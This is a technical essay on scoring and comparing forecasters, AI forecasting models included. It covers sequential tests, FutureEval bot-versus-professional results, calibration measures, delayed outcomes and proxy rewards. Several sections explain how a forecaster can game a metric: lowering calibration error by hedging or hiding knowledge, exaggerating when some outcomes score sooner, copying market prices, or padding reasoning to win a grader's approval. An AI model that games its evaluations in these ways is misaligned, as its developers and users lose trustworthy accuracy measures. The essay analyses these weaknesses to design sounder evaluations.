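A 5% significance test wrongly finds a difference between equally good forecasters 5% of the time only if developers choose the number of outcomes in advance and test once. Developers usually watch scores accumulate, and may be tempted to stop when the difference looks convincing. If they test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the error rate rises to about 14%. With ten tests it is about 19%, and if they keep testing forever, they will eventually find a difference even between equally good forecasters.

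*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) offers a way to compare two forecasters that remains valid however often anyone checks the results. In effect, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that one forecaster is, on average, no better than the other. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler's expected wealth is at most $1 whenever the betting stops, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The same idea gives a "confidence sequence", a range for the average score difference that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every moment simultaneously.

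The main version of the method requires only that scores have an upper and a lower limit, as Brier scores do. It does not assume that the weather or the forecasters behave the same way throughout. Diebold and Mariano's widely used 1995 test does make that kind of assumption and also needs a fixed sample size, so it suits a frequently updated AI system less well. Checking continuously makes the range wider, so it takes longer to reach a conclusion.

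Choe and Ramdas compared the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games played from 2010 to 2019. The odds were better on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. Choe and Ramdas also list the forecasts for the seven games of the 2019 World Series. Brier scores for those games, where lower is better, rank the forecasters in almost exactly the wrong order: 0.250 for someone who always said 50%, 0.274 for an imaginary fan who favoured Washington in every game, 0.295 for the odds, and 0.302 for FiveThirtyEight.

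### The FutureEval tournaments

Metaculus's FutureEval series compares AI forecasting bots with professional human forecasters on the same questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It forms a team from the ten bots with the best results on other questions, so any luck that helped a bot get chosen doesn't count toward the team's score. It then combines the ten bots' forecasts, usually by taking the median. On a yes-or-no question, the team's score is 100 times the difference between its log score and the professionals', which equals 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals gave to what happened.

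Wilson gives the bot team's average score for each season since 2024. Negative numbers mean that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
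| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is tiny, equivalent to giving the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question 70% rather than 69.8%. Its two-sided p-value is 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

The summer result doesn't show that the teams are equally good, because it is consistent with a 6-point lead for either the professionals or the bots. The gap of 0.26 and its p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the summer interval in the table. The spring result is arguably better evidence of near parity because its interval is narrower, even though its gap is larger. A tournament as noisy as the summer one would need over a thousand times as many questions to detect a true gap of 0.26, and few users would care about a gap that small.

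The bots' apparent slide further behind over the first four seasons may be noise, because a constant score of −15 fits all four intervals. The improvement of almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is about four standard errors, so luck is a poor explanation for it. The change from spring to summer has a p-value of 0.784, so it doesn't show whether the bots improved further.

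Rankings of individuals are less reliable. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot over the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. But if all 274 bots that took part were equally skilled and their luck was independent, the luckiest would finish almost three standard errors above its true level, and bots that gamble on extreme forecasts increase the chance of a lucky winner. A combined forecast from all 274 scored −12.08, so the finding of near parity applies to a carefully chosen team, not the typical entrant.

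The comparison on ForecastBench is uncertain too. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a one-sided p-value of 0.41 in a test of the hypothesis that Cassi AI's system is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. "Parity" there means that the data don't show which is more accurate.

### Judging forecasts only after a disaster

People often ignore forecasts until something terrible happens, and then ask who saw it coming. This rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. Suppose a forecaster believes that a disaster has probability p and reports q, but receives a Brier score only if the disaster happens. Its expected loss is p(1 − q)², which is lowest at q = 1 for any p above zero. The log score has the same flaw when used this way. Both scores are proper only if they also count the cases where no disaster happens.

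*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. A "perfect" forecaster reported the predictable part. An "extremist" always reported the predictable part plus 2.5, which is far more than the typical size of an outcome. Across all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

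After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 and upheld a reduced sentence for the official. A seismologist who expected such prosecutions, and no penalty for false alarms, would have an incentive to issue warnings constantly. Similarly, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis, but a fair assessment would also count the crises they predicted that never happened. A fair assessment of forecasts of AI progress would likewise count both the milestones that AI reached early and those that people expected but it has not reached.

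Selecting cases by the forecast is safe. If a hospital looks at all the patients to whom a model gave a risk above 40%, whether they lived or died, a good model will still look good. For quantities such as temperature, a weather service can also use a weighted version of the CRPS that counts only the Brier scores for temperature thresholds above, say, 35 degrees. The service still applies it to every day, so a false alarm on a mild day worsens the forecaster's score, and the score stays proper.

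Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to weight scores toward extreme events for single-number forecasts, as can be done for probability forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) provides one. For both kinds of forecast, weighting ignores some of the information in the record. Lerch and colleagues argue from a classic theorem in statistics that tests based on the ordinary log score are better at telling two forecasters apart. A developer with a short record may therefore learn more from the ordinary score, even if users care about extreme events.

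### Calibration measures and how to game them

Calibration seems easier to check than skill, because it needs no rival forecaster. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. If a forecaster makes n forecasts in total and states probability q on n_q occasions, and the event happens on a share ȳ_q of those occasions, then

ECE = Σ (n_q / n) × |ȳ_q − q|

where the sum runs over all the probabilities stated. In the earlier example with 20 days, forecasters A and B had an ECE of zero, and the overconfident C had 0.19. When a forecaster states many different probabilities, analysts usually sort them into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and compare averages within each bin.

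Even an honest forecaster that knows the true probabilities will have a positive expected calibration error (ECE) on average, because observed frequencies vary by chance. If the true chance of rain is 70% on each of 100 days and the forecaster says so every time, its ECE will average about 0.037. A forecaster can often lower its average ECE by giving less informative forecasts.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) discusses an extreme case. Suppose the true probability is different every day, always lies between one third and two thirds, and averages 50%. A forecaster who reports it exactly never states the same number twice. Each observed frequency then comes from a single day and is 0 or 1, so without bins the ECE is at least 0.33. Over 1,000 days, someone who always says 50% would have an ECE of about 0.013. Even someone who always says slightly more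 than 50%, and is therefore miscalibrated, would have a lower ECE than the forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

Bins make this less extreme but don't remove the incentive. If a forecaster replaces all its forecasts with their average, its ECE can't rise, because errors in opposite directions now cancel. Suppose it rains on nine of the ten days B gives 80% and on one of the ten days B gives 20%. B's ECE is 0.1, while A, who always says 50%, still has an ECE of zero. Hartline and colleagues prove that the same trick works against the other calibration measures in use before theirs. B does better than A on the Brier score, with 0.10 against 0.25. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by ECE alone may well select the one that stays closest to the base rate.

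A forecaster that sees each outcome before making its next forecast can use another trick. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes events in groups of three. The first is a fair coin toss, the second certainly won't happen and the third certainly will, so an honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 groups, the coin will rarely land heads exactly 50 times, so the honest forecaster's ECE averages about 0.013.

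A dishonest forecaster also says 50% for the coin. It then says 50% for the event that can't happen if the coin lands heads, or for the event that is certain if it lands tails. Each group then contains two events forecast at 50%, and exactly one of them happens, so the ECE is zero. The forecaster gets perfect calibration by hiding what it knew about one event in three, but this doubles its Brier score from 0.083 to 0.167.

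The example is artificial, but Haghtalab and colleagues show that a popular smoothed version of ECE has a similar weakness for almost any series of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0% and 100%. They address this by calculating the smoothed error on a random selection of the events. A forecaster doesn't know which errors will count, so it gains little from trying to make them cancel out. Honesty is then close to the best strategy, in that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable.

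### Measures that reward honesty

Hartline and colleagues found a measure that is perfectly truthful when the outcomes are independent and the forecaster makes all its forecasts before seeing any of them. Choose a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and divide the forecasts into those below t and the rest. In each part, add up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and square the total. Then add the two squares, divide by n² and average over all thresholds:

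average over t of [ (Σ_{qᵢ<t} (qᵢ − yᵢ))² + (Σ_{qᵢ≥t} (qᵢ − yᵢ))² ] / n²

In the 20-day example, this gives zero for A and B and 0.018 for C. It works because, for any fixed group of independent events with true probabilities pᵢ,

expected value of (Σ(qᵢ − yᵢ))² = (Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ))² + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which is zero if it reports the truth. The second is chance variation. Adding the two parts together counts each event's chance variation exactly once, wherever the threshold falls, so the forecaster can't reduce it by changing its forecasts. The usual squared version of binned ECE divides each bin's square by the number of forecasts in the bin. With that division, chance variation contributes more when the forecasts occupy more bins, so a forecaster can reduce it by putting all its forecasts in one bin.

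*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, August 2026) proves that when forecasts are made one after another, no calibration measure can be exactly truthful and also meet two basic requirements. With enough data, the measure must give calibrated forecasts an expected error near zero, and it must not do so for miscalibrated forecasts.

An example shows why, for measures that ignore the order of the events. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of heads for each of ten fair coin tosses, and then the probabilities of ten events that are certain to happen. About one time in a thousand, all ten tosses land tails. An honest forecaster would then have given 50% to ten events that didn't happen and 100% to ten that did, and its record would look badly miscalibrated. If it instead kept saying 50% for the ten certain events, exactly half of the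 20 events would happen, matching its forecasts. When the runs of tosses and certain events are long enough, any measure that meets the two requirements must give the dishonest record a lower error. A forecaster who lies only in this rare situation therefore has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

The general proof also covers measures that depend on order. But the gain from lying that it guarantees shrinks exponentially as the record grows, because the forecaster has to wait for a very unlikely run of outcomes. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures under which the largest possible gain from lying is almost as small, by subtracting an allowance for sampling error from an existing calibration measure and then adding a small amount of the Brier score. The theorem therefore matters much less to a developer than the large incentives to lie under ordinary ECE.

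A further conflict arises if a calibration measure must also protect users, so that a low error guarantees that anyone who acts on the forecasts does almost as well as they would have done with the base rate. Qiao and Zhao (2025) prove in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that such a measure can't also be close to truthful and give low errors to correct forecasts in every case. The conflict mostly disappears if the true probabilities vary slightly at random, as real ones probably do, so that they don't sit exactly at the point where a user would change their decision. The simplest safe practice is still to rank forecasters by a proper score and use calibration to diagnose what went wrong, as Murphy's decomposition allows.

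### Passing a test without knowing anything

Passing a calibration test may not show that a forecaster knows anything. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone with no knowledge of the weather can produce forecasts that are calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The forecaster has to randomize, because if its method were predictable, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and the forecasts would never be calibrated. If the forecaster picks at random between, say, 49% and 51%, the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing which number will come up.

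Alvaro Sandroni extended this in 2003 from calibration to a very broad class of tests, in which a tester asks for a probability each day, observes the outcomes for a fixed number of days and then passes or fails the forecaster. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass with a probability of at least 95%, whatever those probabilities are, then a forecaster who knows the test but not the true probabilities can also pass by randomizing their forecasts, with a probability of at least 95% less an amount as small as one likes. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) sets out the argument, which treats the test as a game.

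To pass the test, the forecaster chooses a theory, which is a rule that gives a probability for the next day's outcome after any possible history. An imaginary opponent chooses the process that generates the outcomes, aiming to make the forecaster fail.

1. If the forecaster knew the opponent's choice, it could announce the true process and pass with a probability of at least 95%, by the design of the test.

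2. The opponent can't prevent this by choosing the process at random. A lottery over processes is itself a process, with its own probability for each day, and the forecaster could announce that one.

3. So for every strategy the opponent might use, the forecaster has a reply that passes at least 95% of the time. A minimax theorem, a standard result about games of pure conflict, then implies that one randomized strategy does essentially as well against every process. The forecaster can use it without knowing the opponent's choice.

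The result assumes that the tester is willing to pass a correct forecaster under any process, that the forecaster knows the test and can randomize, and that the verdict depends only on the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way. Eran Shmaya showed in 2008 that an infinite record doesn't help the tester if the other assumptions hold. The result proves only that a strategy for passing the test exists. Finding one may be very hard for a complicated test, although practical methods are available for calibration tests.

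This is consistent with the properties of proper scores. An ignorant forecaster who always says 50% passes many calibration tests but gets a Brier score of 0.25. If the events are like coin tosses, no forecaster could expect a better score. A test that required a score below 0.20 would sometimes fail a perfectly informed forecaster, so it wouldn't meet the theorem's conditions. Without knowing how predictable the events are, a tester can't always tell an ignorant forecaster from an informed one who is justifiably uncertain.

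The difficulty also matters for paying experts. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a client who offers a fee for a theory and a larger penalty if the theory fails a test. The client hopes that only informed experts will accept, but if the test can be manipulated, a charlatan can also accept, confident of passing.

### Ways around the theorems

A tester can avoid this problem by knowing more about the events. Suppose the tester knows that each outcome comes from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and that an informed forecaster knows the bias. The tester can then require the same forecast every day and check it against the long-run frequency. The ignorant strategy fails here because a lottery between a 20% coin and an 80% coin isn't a coin with a fixed bias, so the second step of the argument no longer holds.

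Sandroni and Shmaya study the wider class that includes such lotteries, in which the order of the outcomes carries no information. For this class, there is a test that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass, but it requires an infinite record, and any finite record leaves room for manipulation. Since real records are finite, the result is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

A tester can also examine the forecaster's whole theory, including what it would have predicted after events that didn't happen. Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test of this kind that an informed forecaster is certain to pass. For any randomized strategy an ignorant forecaster uses, there are outcome sequences on which it is certain to fail. The remaining sequences form a topologically small set, but such a set can still be very probable. For any finite list of possible processes, the ignorant forecaster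 can still make its chance of passing as close to certainty as it likes. A language model would be much easier to question about hypothetical histories than a person, but the same limit would apply.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, define an expert as someone who can find things out. In their test, a client pays a forecaster a fee to name the least likely outcome, then charges a penalty if the outcome the forecaster names occurs. Suppose one of two outcomes has a 75% chance, but nobody knows which. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the likelier outcome 75% of the time. By naming the other outcome, the expert reduces the chance of a penalty to 37.5%. With a fee of $45, a penalty of $100 and a study costing $5, the expert expects to gain $2.50. A charlatan who thinks the outcomes are equally likely expects to lose $5 and should refuse the test.

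For AI forecasters that search for evidence, this idea fits better than the older assumption that an expert knows the true probabilities from the start. It is only a partial solution, because a charlatan with strong opinions would still accept the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan.

The most practical escape is to compare forecasters with each other. For each event, divide the probability that one forecaster gave to what happened by the probability the other gave, and multiply these ratios together over the whole record. The result is the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the total difference between their log scores. If one forecaster reports the true probability p and its rival reports q, the expected value of the rival's ratio for one event is

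p × (q/p) + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1

The rival therefore can't expect to increase the ratio, even by randomizing. As with the gambler who starts with $1, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Although an ignorant forecaster can pass a test when tested alone, it can't reliably beat an informed competitor.

*On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) reviews Al-Najjar and Weinstein's earlier result that, if one forecaster knows the true process and the other is uninformed, either this test identifies the informed one or their forecasts turn out to be close. The paper also proves that a long-run version of the test is essentially the only one that treats both forecasters alike, never picks the wrong forecaster when one knows the truth, and meets a mild condition that stops it from being indecisive too often. Even this version must sometimes be inconclusive.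 If neither forecaster knows the truth, the winner may only be the less ignorant of the two.

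## Scoring when outcomes arrive late or rarely

Comparing a forecaster with its rivals requires outcomes, and a deployed forecaster has to wait for them. Its developers therefore keep a queue of forecasts they can't score yet. They store each forecast with the time the model made it, and nobody may change the forecast afterwards. When the answer is due, a program looks up the outcome, calculates the score and attaches it to the stored forecast for use in training.

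### FutureWorld's daily cycle

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a daily queue of forecasting questions. A program collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes questions that are trivial, unsafe to publish or impossible to settle from public evidence. About 2,047 remain on a typical day, and the program keeps 500, chosen to balance the subjects and avoid near-duplicates.

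At 20:00 the model in training receives the questions, all due to resolve the next day. It makes four separate attempts at each question and must search the web at least once in each attempt before giving a probability. The system stores every attempt, including the searches. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes, using a separate procedure for each source. The reward for an attempt is minus its Brier score, or −1 if the model failed to give a valid probability. The training algorithm favours attempts that scored higher than the others on the same question.

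Other systems use a language model to resolve questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a resolver that is a fixed model and is given later information but not the forecasts, so the model in training can't influence how questions resolve.

Over five days, an average of 35.65% of FutureWorld's questions had no usable answer at lookup time, because some websites had not yet published the result and some organisers had postponed or cancelled the event. The system discards these questions, which leaves about 320 of the 500. Discarding them can bias training if they differ from the rest. For example, if airports were slow to report their worst delays, a model trained only on the reports that arrived on time would learn to expect too few delays. For a separate daily benchmark, Han and colleagues wait two days instead of one, which leaves fewer questions unresolved.

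They trained three small open models, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They then tested the original and all eight daily versions of each model on the same 500 questions. Accuracy and Brier scores generally improved over the eight days, and expected calibration error gradually fell. The trained models also did better on a five-day benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, where they sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

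These results show that a model can learn from real outcomes that arrive a day late, but what the models learned is less clear. Some of the gain may come from giving valid probabilities more often, and a comparison with models trained on scrambled outcomes would show how much. The models could also find prediction-market odds in their searches, so they may partly have learned to look up those odds.

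### Which questions resolve first

FutureWorld avoids long waits by asking only about the next day. Most users also want forecasts for next month or next year, but when a record mixes time horizons, most of the resolved outcomes come from the short-range questions. Suppose a developer asks ten one-week questions and ten one-year questions every week. After six months, about 260 of the one-week questions have resolved and none of the one-year questions have. Even after eighteen months, three-quarters of the outcomes come from one-week questions. An average score over this record mainly measures short-range forecasting, so the developer should report a separate score for each time horizon.

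Questions with deadlines create a less obvious bias, because they can resolve "yes" early but can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Suppose 100 unrelated events each have a 24% chance of happening within a year, a forecaster correctly gives each one 24%, and two of them happen each month. After six months, 12 questions have resolved "yes" and the other 88 are still open. Every resolved question is a "yes", so someone who had said 100% to everything would have a perfect Brier score. Counting the 88 open questions as "no" doesn't help, because the observed frequency is then 12% and the correct forecasts look twice as high as they should be.

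The bias is harder to notice when the record also contains scheduled events, such as elections. If the developer adds 100 resolved scheduled events that each also had a 24% chance of a "yes", the record contains 36 "yes" answers out of 112, or 32%. Training on this record would push the model's forecasts too high.

Lehmann (2025) measured this effect on Metaculus in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. Of 2,018 questions that had resolved by August 2024, only 35 had deadlines still in the future. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 questions raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts, a large shift from 1.7% of the questions. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

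The remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is already known. A developer can do this by grouping forecasts into cohorts by when the model made them, and scoring each cohort only after its last deadline. The wait can be very long. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest in 2019, in an area where the forecast chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 was under 10%. Scoring the forecasts on that earthquake alone could make them look too low, because the areas that have been quiet so far can't be scored until 2038.

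Lehmann therefore prefers forecasts that spread the probability over time. In the example with 100 events, the forecaster would also have given each event a 12% chance of happening within six months. After six months, the developer could score all 100 of these forecasts, with 12 resolved "yes" and 88 resolved "no".

### When a "yes" pays sooner

In those examples the forecaster was honest and the record was misleading. Delay can also give a forecaster a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a "yes" outcome counts w times as much as a "no" outcome. The expected Brier loss is then

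wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

and the best report is q = wp/(wp + 1 − p), which is higher than p whenever w is above 1. The log score has the same best report.

Impatience can make a forecaster weight rewards differently depending on the outcome. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) gives the example of a best-of-three series in which Alice has won the first game. She can win the series in the second game but can lose it only in the third. If each remaining game is a coin toss, her chance of winning the series is 75%. A forecaster who values a reward after the second game 10% more than one after the third would report about 76%, and one who values the earlier reward twice as much would report 83%. If the question were whether her opponent would win, the same impatience would make the forecast too low.

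Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in forecasts by 202 people on Metaculus, using only questions whose deadlines had passed. Of the events that people gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of the scheduled ones happened, compared with only 17.1% of those that could happen at any time before a deadline. The gap remained after they adjusted for topic and compared each person's forecasts on the two kinds of question.

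They attribute the gap to impatience, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. By the formula above, turning a belief of 17.1% into a report of 25% takes a w of about 1.6, so forecasters would have to value an early reward at least 60% more than a late one. That is a strong preference when the rewards are reputation points. People may simply overestimate the chance of sudden events.

Some scoring systems create much larger weights. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) analyses a Brier score multiplied by the share of a question's lifetime in which the forecaster took part. Suppose a question has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" in two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" after a year. Someone who forecasts only during the first two weeks takes part for 100% of the question's lifetime if the answer is "yes" and about 4% if it is "no". A "yes" then counts 26 times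 as much, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 74% instead of 10%.

Training a language model can have the same effect as impatience in a forecaster. If the developers stop training before the last deadlines, the late "no" outcomes are never scored, and the rewards push forecasts on those questions toward 100%.

### Patients who drop out of the record

When a hospital loses contact with a patient before the 30 days are up, survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, calls the outcome censored. The usual remedy is to give more weight to similar patients who stayed in contact. Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025), in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, give the standard formula:

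weighted Brier score = (1/n) Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − yᵢ)²

Let G(t) be the probability that the hospital is still in contact with a patient on day t, leaving deaths aside. A patient who died on day t gets a weight of 1/G(t), one known to be alive after 30 days gets 1/G(30), and one the hospital lost contact with earlier gets zero.

Suppose 10 of 100 patients die on day 5. On day 15 the hospital loses contact with 30 of the remaining 90. On day 25, 6 of the other 60 die, and 54 survive the month. Among the 70 patients with known outcomes, 16 died, or 23%. But the hospital kept in contact with only two-thirds of the patients who were alive on day 15, so each of those 60 should count 1.5 times. This gives 10 + 9 = 19 deaths and 81 survivors, a weighted death rate of 19%. The hospital would expect the same rate with no missing patients if those it lost had the same risk as those who stayed.

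Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, derive this weighted score from the general principle of removing from the forecast the same information that is missing from the outcome. For example, if the hospital last saw a patient alive on day 12, the log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to survival past day 12. They prove that scores built this way are proper if dropping out is unrelated to the time of death among patients with the same recorded characteristics.

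The dropout probabilities must also come from a source other than the forecast being scored. Some methods use the forecast to fill in missing patients' outcomes. In simulations where Jonkers and colleagues knew the true probabilities, these methods sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the correct one.

The assumption about dropout often fails. Patients with advanced tumours may die sooner and be more likely to stop attending appointments. If the hospital hasn't recorded how advanced the tumours are, no weighting based on its records can correct for this. In simulations by Lillelund and colleagues, the error of the weighted score grew as the link between dropout and death became stronger, and it grew especially fast when more than about 80% of outcomes were censored. They propose estimating each missing patient's time of death from an assumed strength of that link. This reduced the error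 by 12–16% on average across 12 datasets, but the hospital has to guess the strength because it can't estimate it from its records.

Weights can also become so large that a few patients determine the result. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) sets a minimum of 2% for the estimated probability of continued contact, which limits each weight to 50. This makes the calculation more stable but doesn't correct a wrong model of who drops out.

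A developer could use similar weights for a question queue if answers are late for known reasons, such as a slow website. But the weights can't fix the deadline bias. No question can resolve "no" before its deadline, so there are no early "no" answers to give extra weight to.

### Training on an old forecast

By the time an outcome arrives, the model has usually changed, so the reward applies to an answer from an older version. On FutureWorld's schedule, the two versions are about one update apart, because the model receives Tuesday's questions half an hour before the system looks up Monday's outcomes. With daily updates and questions that take six months to resolve, they would be about 180 updates apart.

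Developers can partly correct for this by weighting each stored answer in training by a ratio, the probability that the current model would give that answer divided by the probability that the old model gave it. If the old model gave an answer 20% of the time and the current one would give it 5% of the time, the answer counts a quarter as much. For an answer thousands of words long, the ratio is a product of thousands of factors and can become extreme. Developers usually cap it, which makes training more stable but introduces some bias. They can also ask the current model the old question again, with only the old evidence, and score the new answer, but this is a backtest, so leakage becomes a danger again.

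Conditions may also change before outcomes arrive. If a hospital adopts a treatment that halves deaths, the 30-day outcomes that arrive over the next month still come from patients admitted under the old treatment. For forecasts of five-year survival, the same problem lasts five years. The ratio corrects only for changes in the model, so it doesn't fix this problem.

### Market prices and later forecasts

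Developers can avoid the wait by scoring a forecast against a stand-in signal that they know before the outcome, most commonly a prediction market price. If the forecast is q and the price is m, the loss is (q − m)², so the forecaster minimizes its expected loss by reporting the price it expects. That price equals its honest probability only if it thinks the market is right on average.

Prices have the advantage of being much less noisy than outcomes. If the true probability is 70%, the outcome has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 around it. A price that is typically off by five percentage points has a variance of 0.0025, which is 84 times smaller. But the noise in outcomes averages out over many questions, and a consistent error in prices does not. Xu and colleagues list thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes as possible sources of such errors. Training on prices also penalizes a model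 for disagreeing with the market even when the model is right, and a model that can see the price can score well just by copying it.

A later price can be a better target than the current one, because it reflects more information. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a hypothetical market on whether the world will have warmed by at least 2 degrees by 2121. A trader who expects fast warming buys "yes" at 50 cents. Ten years of fast warming raise the price to 80 cents, so the trader can sell at a profit 90 years before the question resolves. This works only if information arrives gradually, so it would be much less useful for a question whose answer stays unclear until shortly before it resolves.

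A forecast can also be scored against any later forecast that is calibrated and uses all the earlier evidence. On average, the later forecast will equal the probability that today's evidence supports, so forecasting that probability minimizes the expected squared difference from the later forecast, just as it does from the outcome. But if the same model makes both forecasts, they can agree without being accurate, as they do when a model always outputs 50%.

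Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, use repeated forecasts more cautiously. Their system, Milkyway, forecasts an open question several times and compares its notes from each attempt. If new evidence shows that it missed something, it writes short advice for the next attempt, such as which source to check or when to stay uncertain. It doesn't store its earlier probabilities in this advice or change the model itself. Once the question resolves, the system can use the outcome to keep, revise or delete the advice.

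Milkyway did well on two live benchmarks, and controlled comparisons suggest that forecasting again with the advice worked better than forecasting again without it. Wei and colleagues measured improvement only on later forecasts of the same question. They did not separately test whether the advice also helps with new questions, which matters more to a developer who wants a generally better forecaster.

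### Consistency checks and agreement with peers

Some checks need neither an outcome nor a market. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and an event can't be more likely to happen by June than by December. A forecaster that breaks such a rule has made a mistake. Passing the checks proves little, because a forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes the first one perfectly. A forecaster with consistent beliefs gets a perfect result by reporting them honestly, but it would get the same result with any other consistent set of numbers. The checks penalize a forecaster with inconsistent beliefs for reporting them honestly.

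Peer prediction scores a forecaster on how well its report predicts another forecaster's report. Suppose two forecasters each see a private clue about whether it will rain, each clue is right 80% of the time, and rain and no rain are equally likely beforehand. If the first sees a clue for rain, the chance that the second has also seen one is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The scoring system uses these odds to treat a report of "rain" as a 68% prediction that the other will say "rain", and a report of "dry" as a 32% prediction. Under a proper score, the first forecaster does best by reporting honestly, as long as the second is honest.

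But if the second forecaster always says "rain", the first does best by always saying "rain" too, so the scheme can reward two forecasters who ignore their clues. Copies of one language model are particularly poor peers because they tend to make the same errors.

Reciprocal scoring is similar, but forecasters directly predict another group's forecast. If the other group is careful and has the same information, a forecaster's best guess of the group's answer may well be the forecaster's own probability. This fails for anyone who knows something unusual. A forecaster who believes the risk is 30%, but expects the other group to say 10%, gets the best score by reporting 10%.

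### Testing market prices as rewards

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, first used a simulation to compare rewards based on probabilities with rewards based on outcomes. Levy took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. One version of a small model received rewards for getting close to the true answer. A second received rewards for getting close to either 0 or 100, chosen by a coin toss weighted by the answer, just as an event with a given probability either happens or doesn't. A third received rewards only for using the right format.

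After 512 examples, the first version gave the correct number about 75% of the time. The version trained on coin tosses averaged about 65%, which was no better than the roughly 67.5% achieved with format alone. In so short a run, the noise eliminated any benefit from the outcomes.

Levy then trained models on the current prices of the 512 busiest questions on the prediction market Polymarket. The score was the expected log score if the market price were the true probability. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from −1.66 to −0.42, and one with 3 billion from −0.98 to −0.31. The much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62. Levy both trained and tested the models on matching prices, so these large gains don't show how well the models would predict outcomes.

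Levy also trained models on realized outcomes, and they ended up predicting 50% for every question. The comparison isn't fair, because those models had different questions and got their information from old versions of Wikipedia articles. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says the outcome-based results were weakened by a detail of the reward calculation that has since been shown to harm calibration.

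FutureWorld's results suggest that noise slows learning from outcomes but doesn't prevent it. Its models were of similar size and improved after eight days. At about 320 usable questions a day, that is roughly 2,600 outcomes, about five times the number of examples in Levy's simulation.

### Grading the reasoning

Another substitute for the outcome is a grade for how the forecaster reached its probability. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade each stage of the research on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes, without seeing the outcome. The model gave each stage a score between 0 and 1, or −1 for a serious fault such as an invented fact.

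Such a reward does not guarantee that a model earns the most by reporting the probability it believes. The reward doesn't depend on whether the event happens, so the stated probability affects it only through the grader's opinion of whether the evidence supports that probability. A model could improve its grade by writing more persuasively. In this experiment, the average response grew from 41,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 47,100 or 51,500, depending on the training algorithm. The extra length may reflect better reasoning or writing that only serves to raise the grade.

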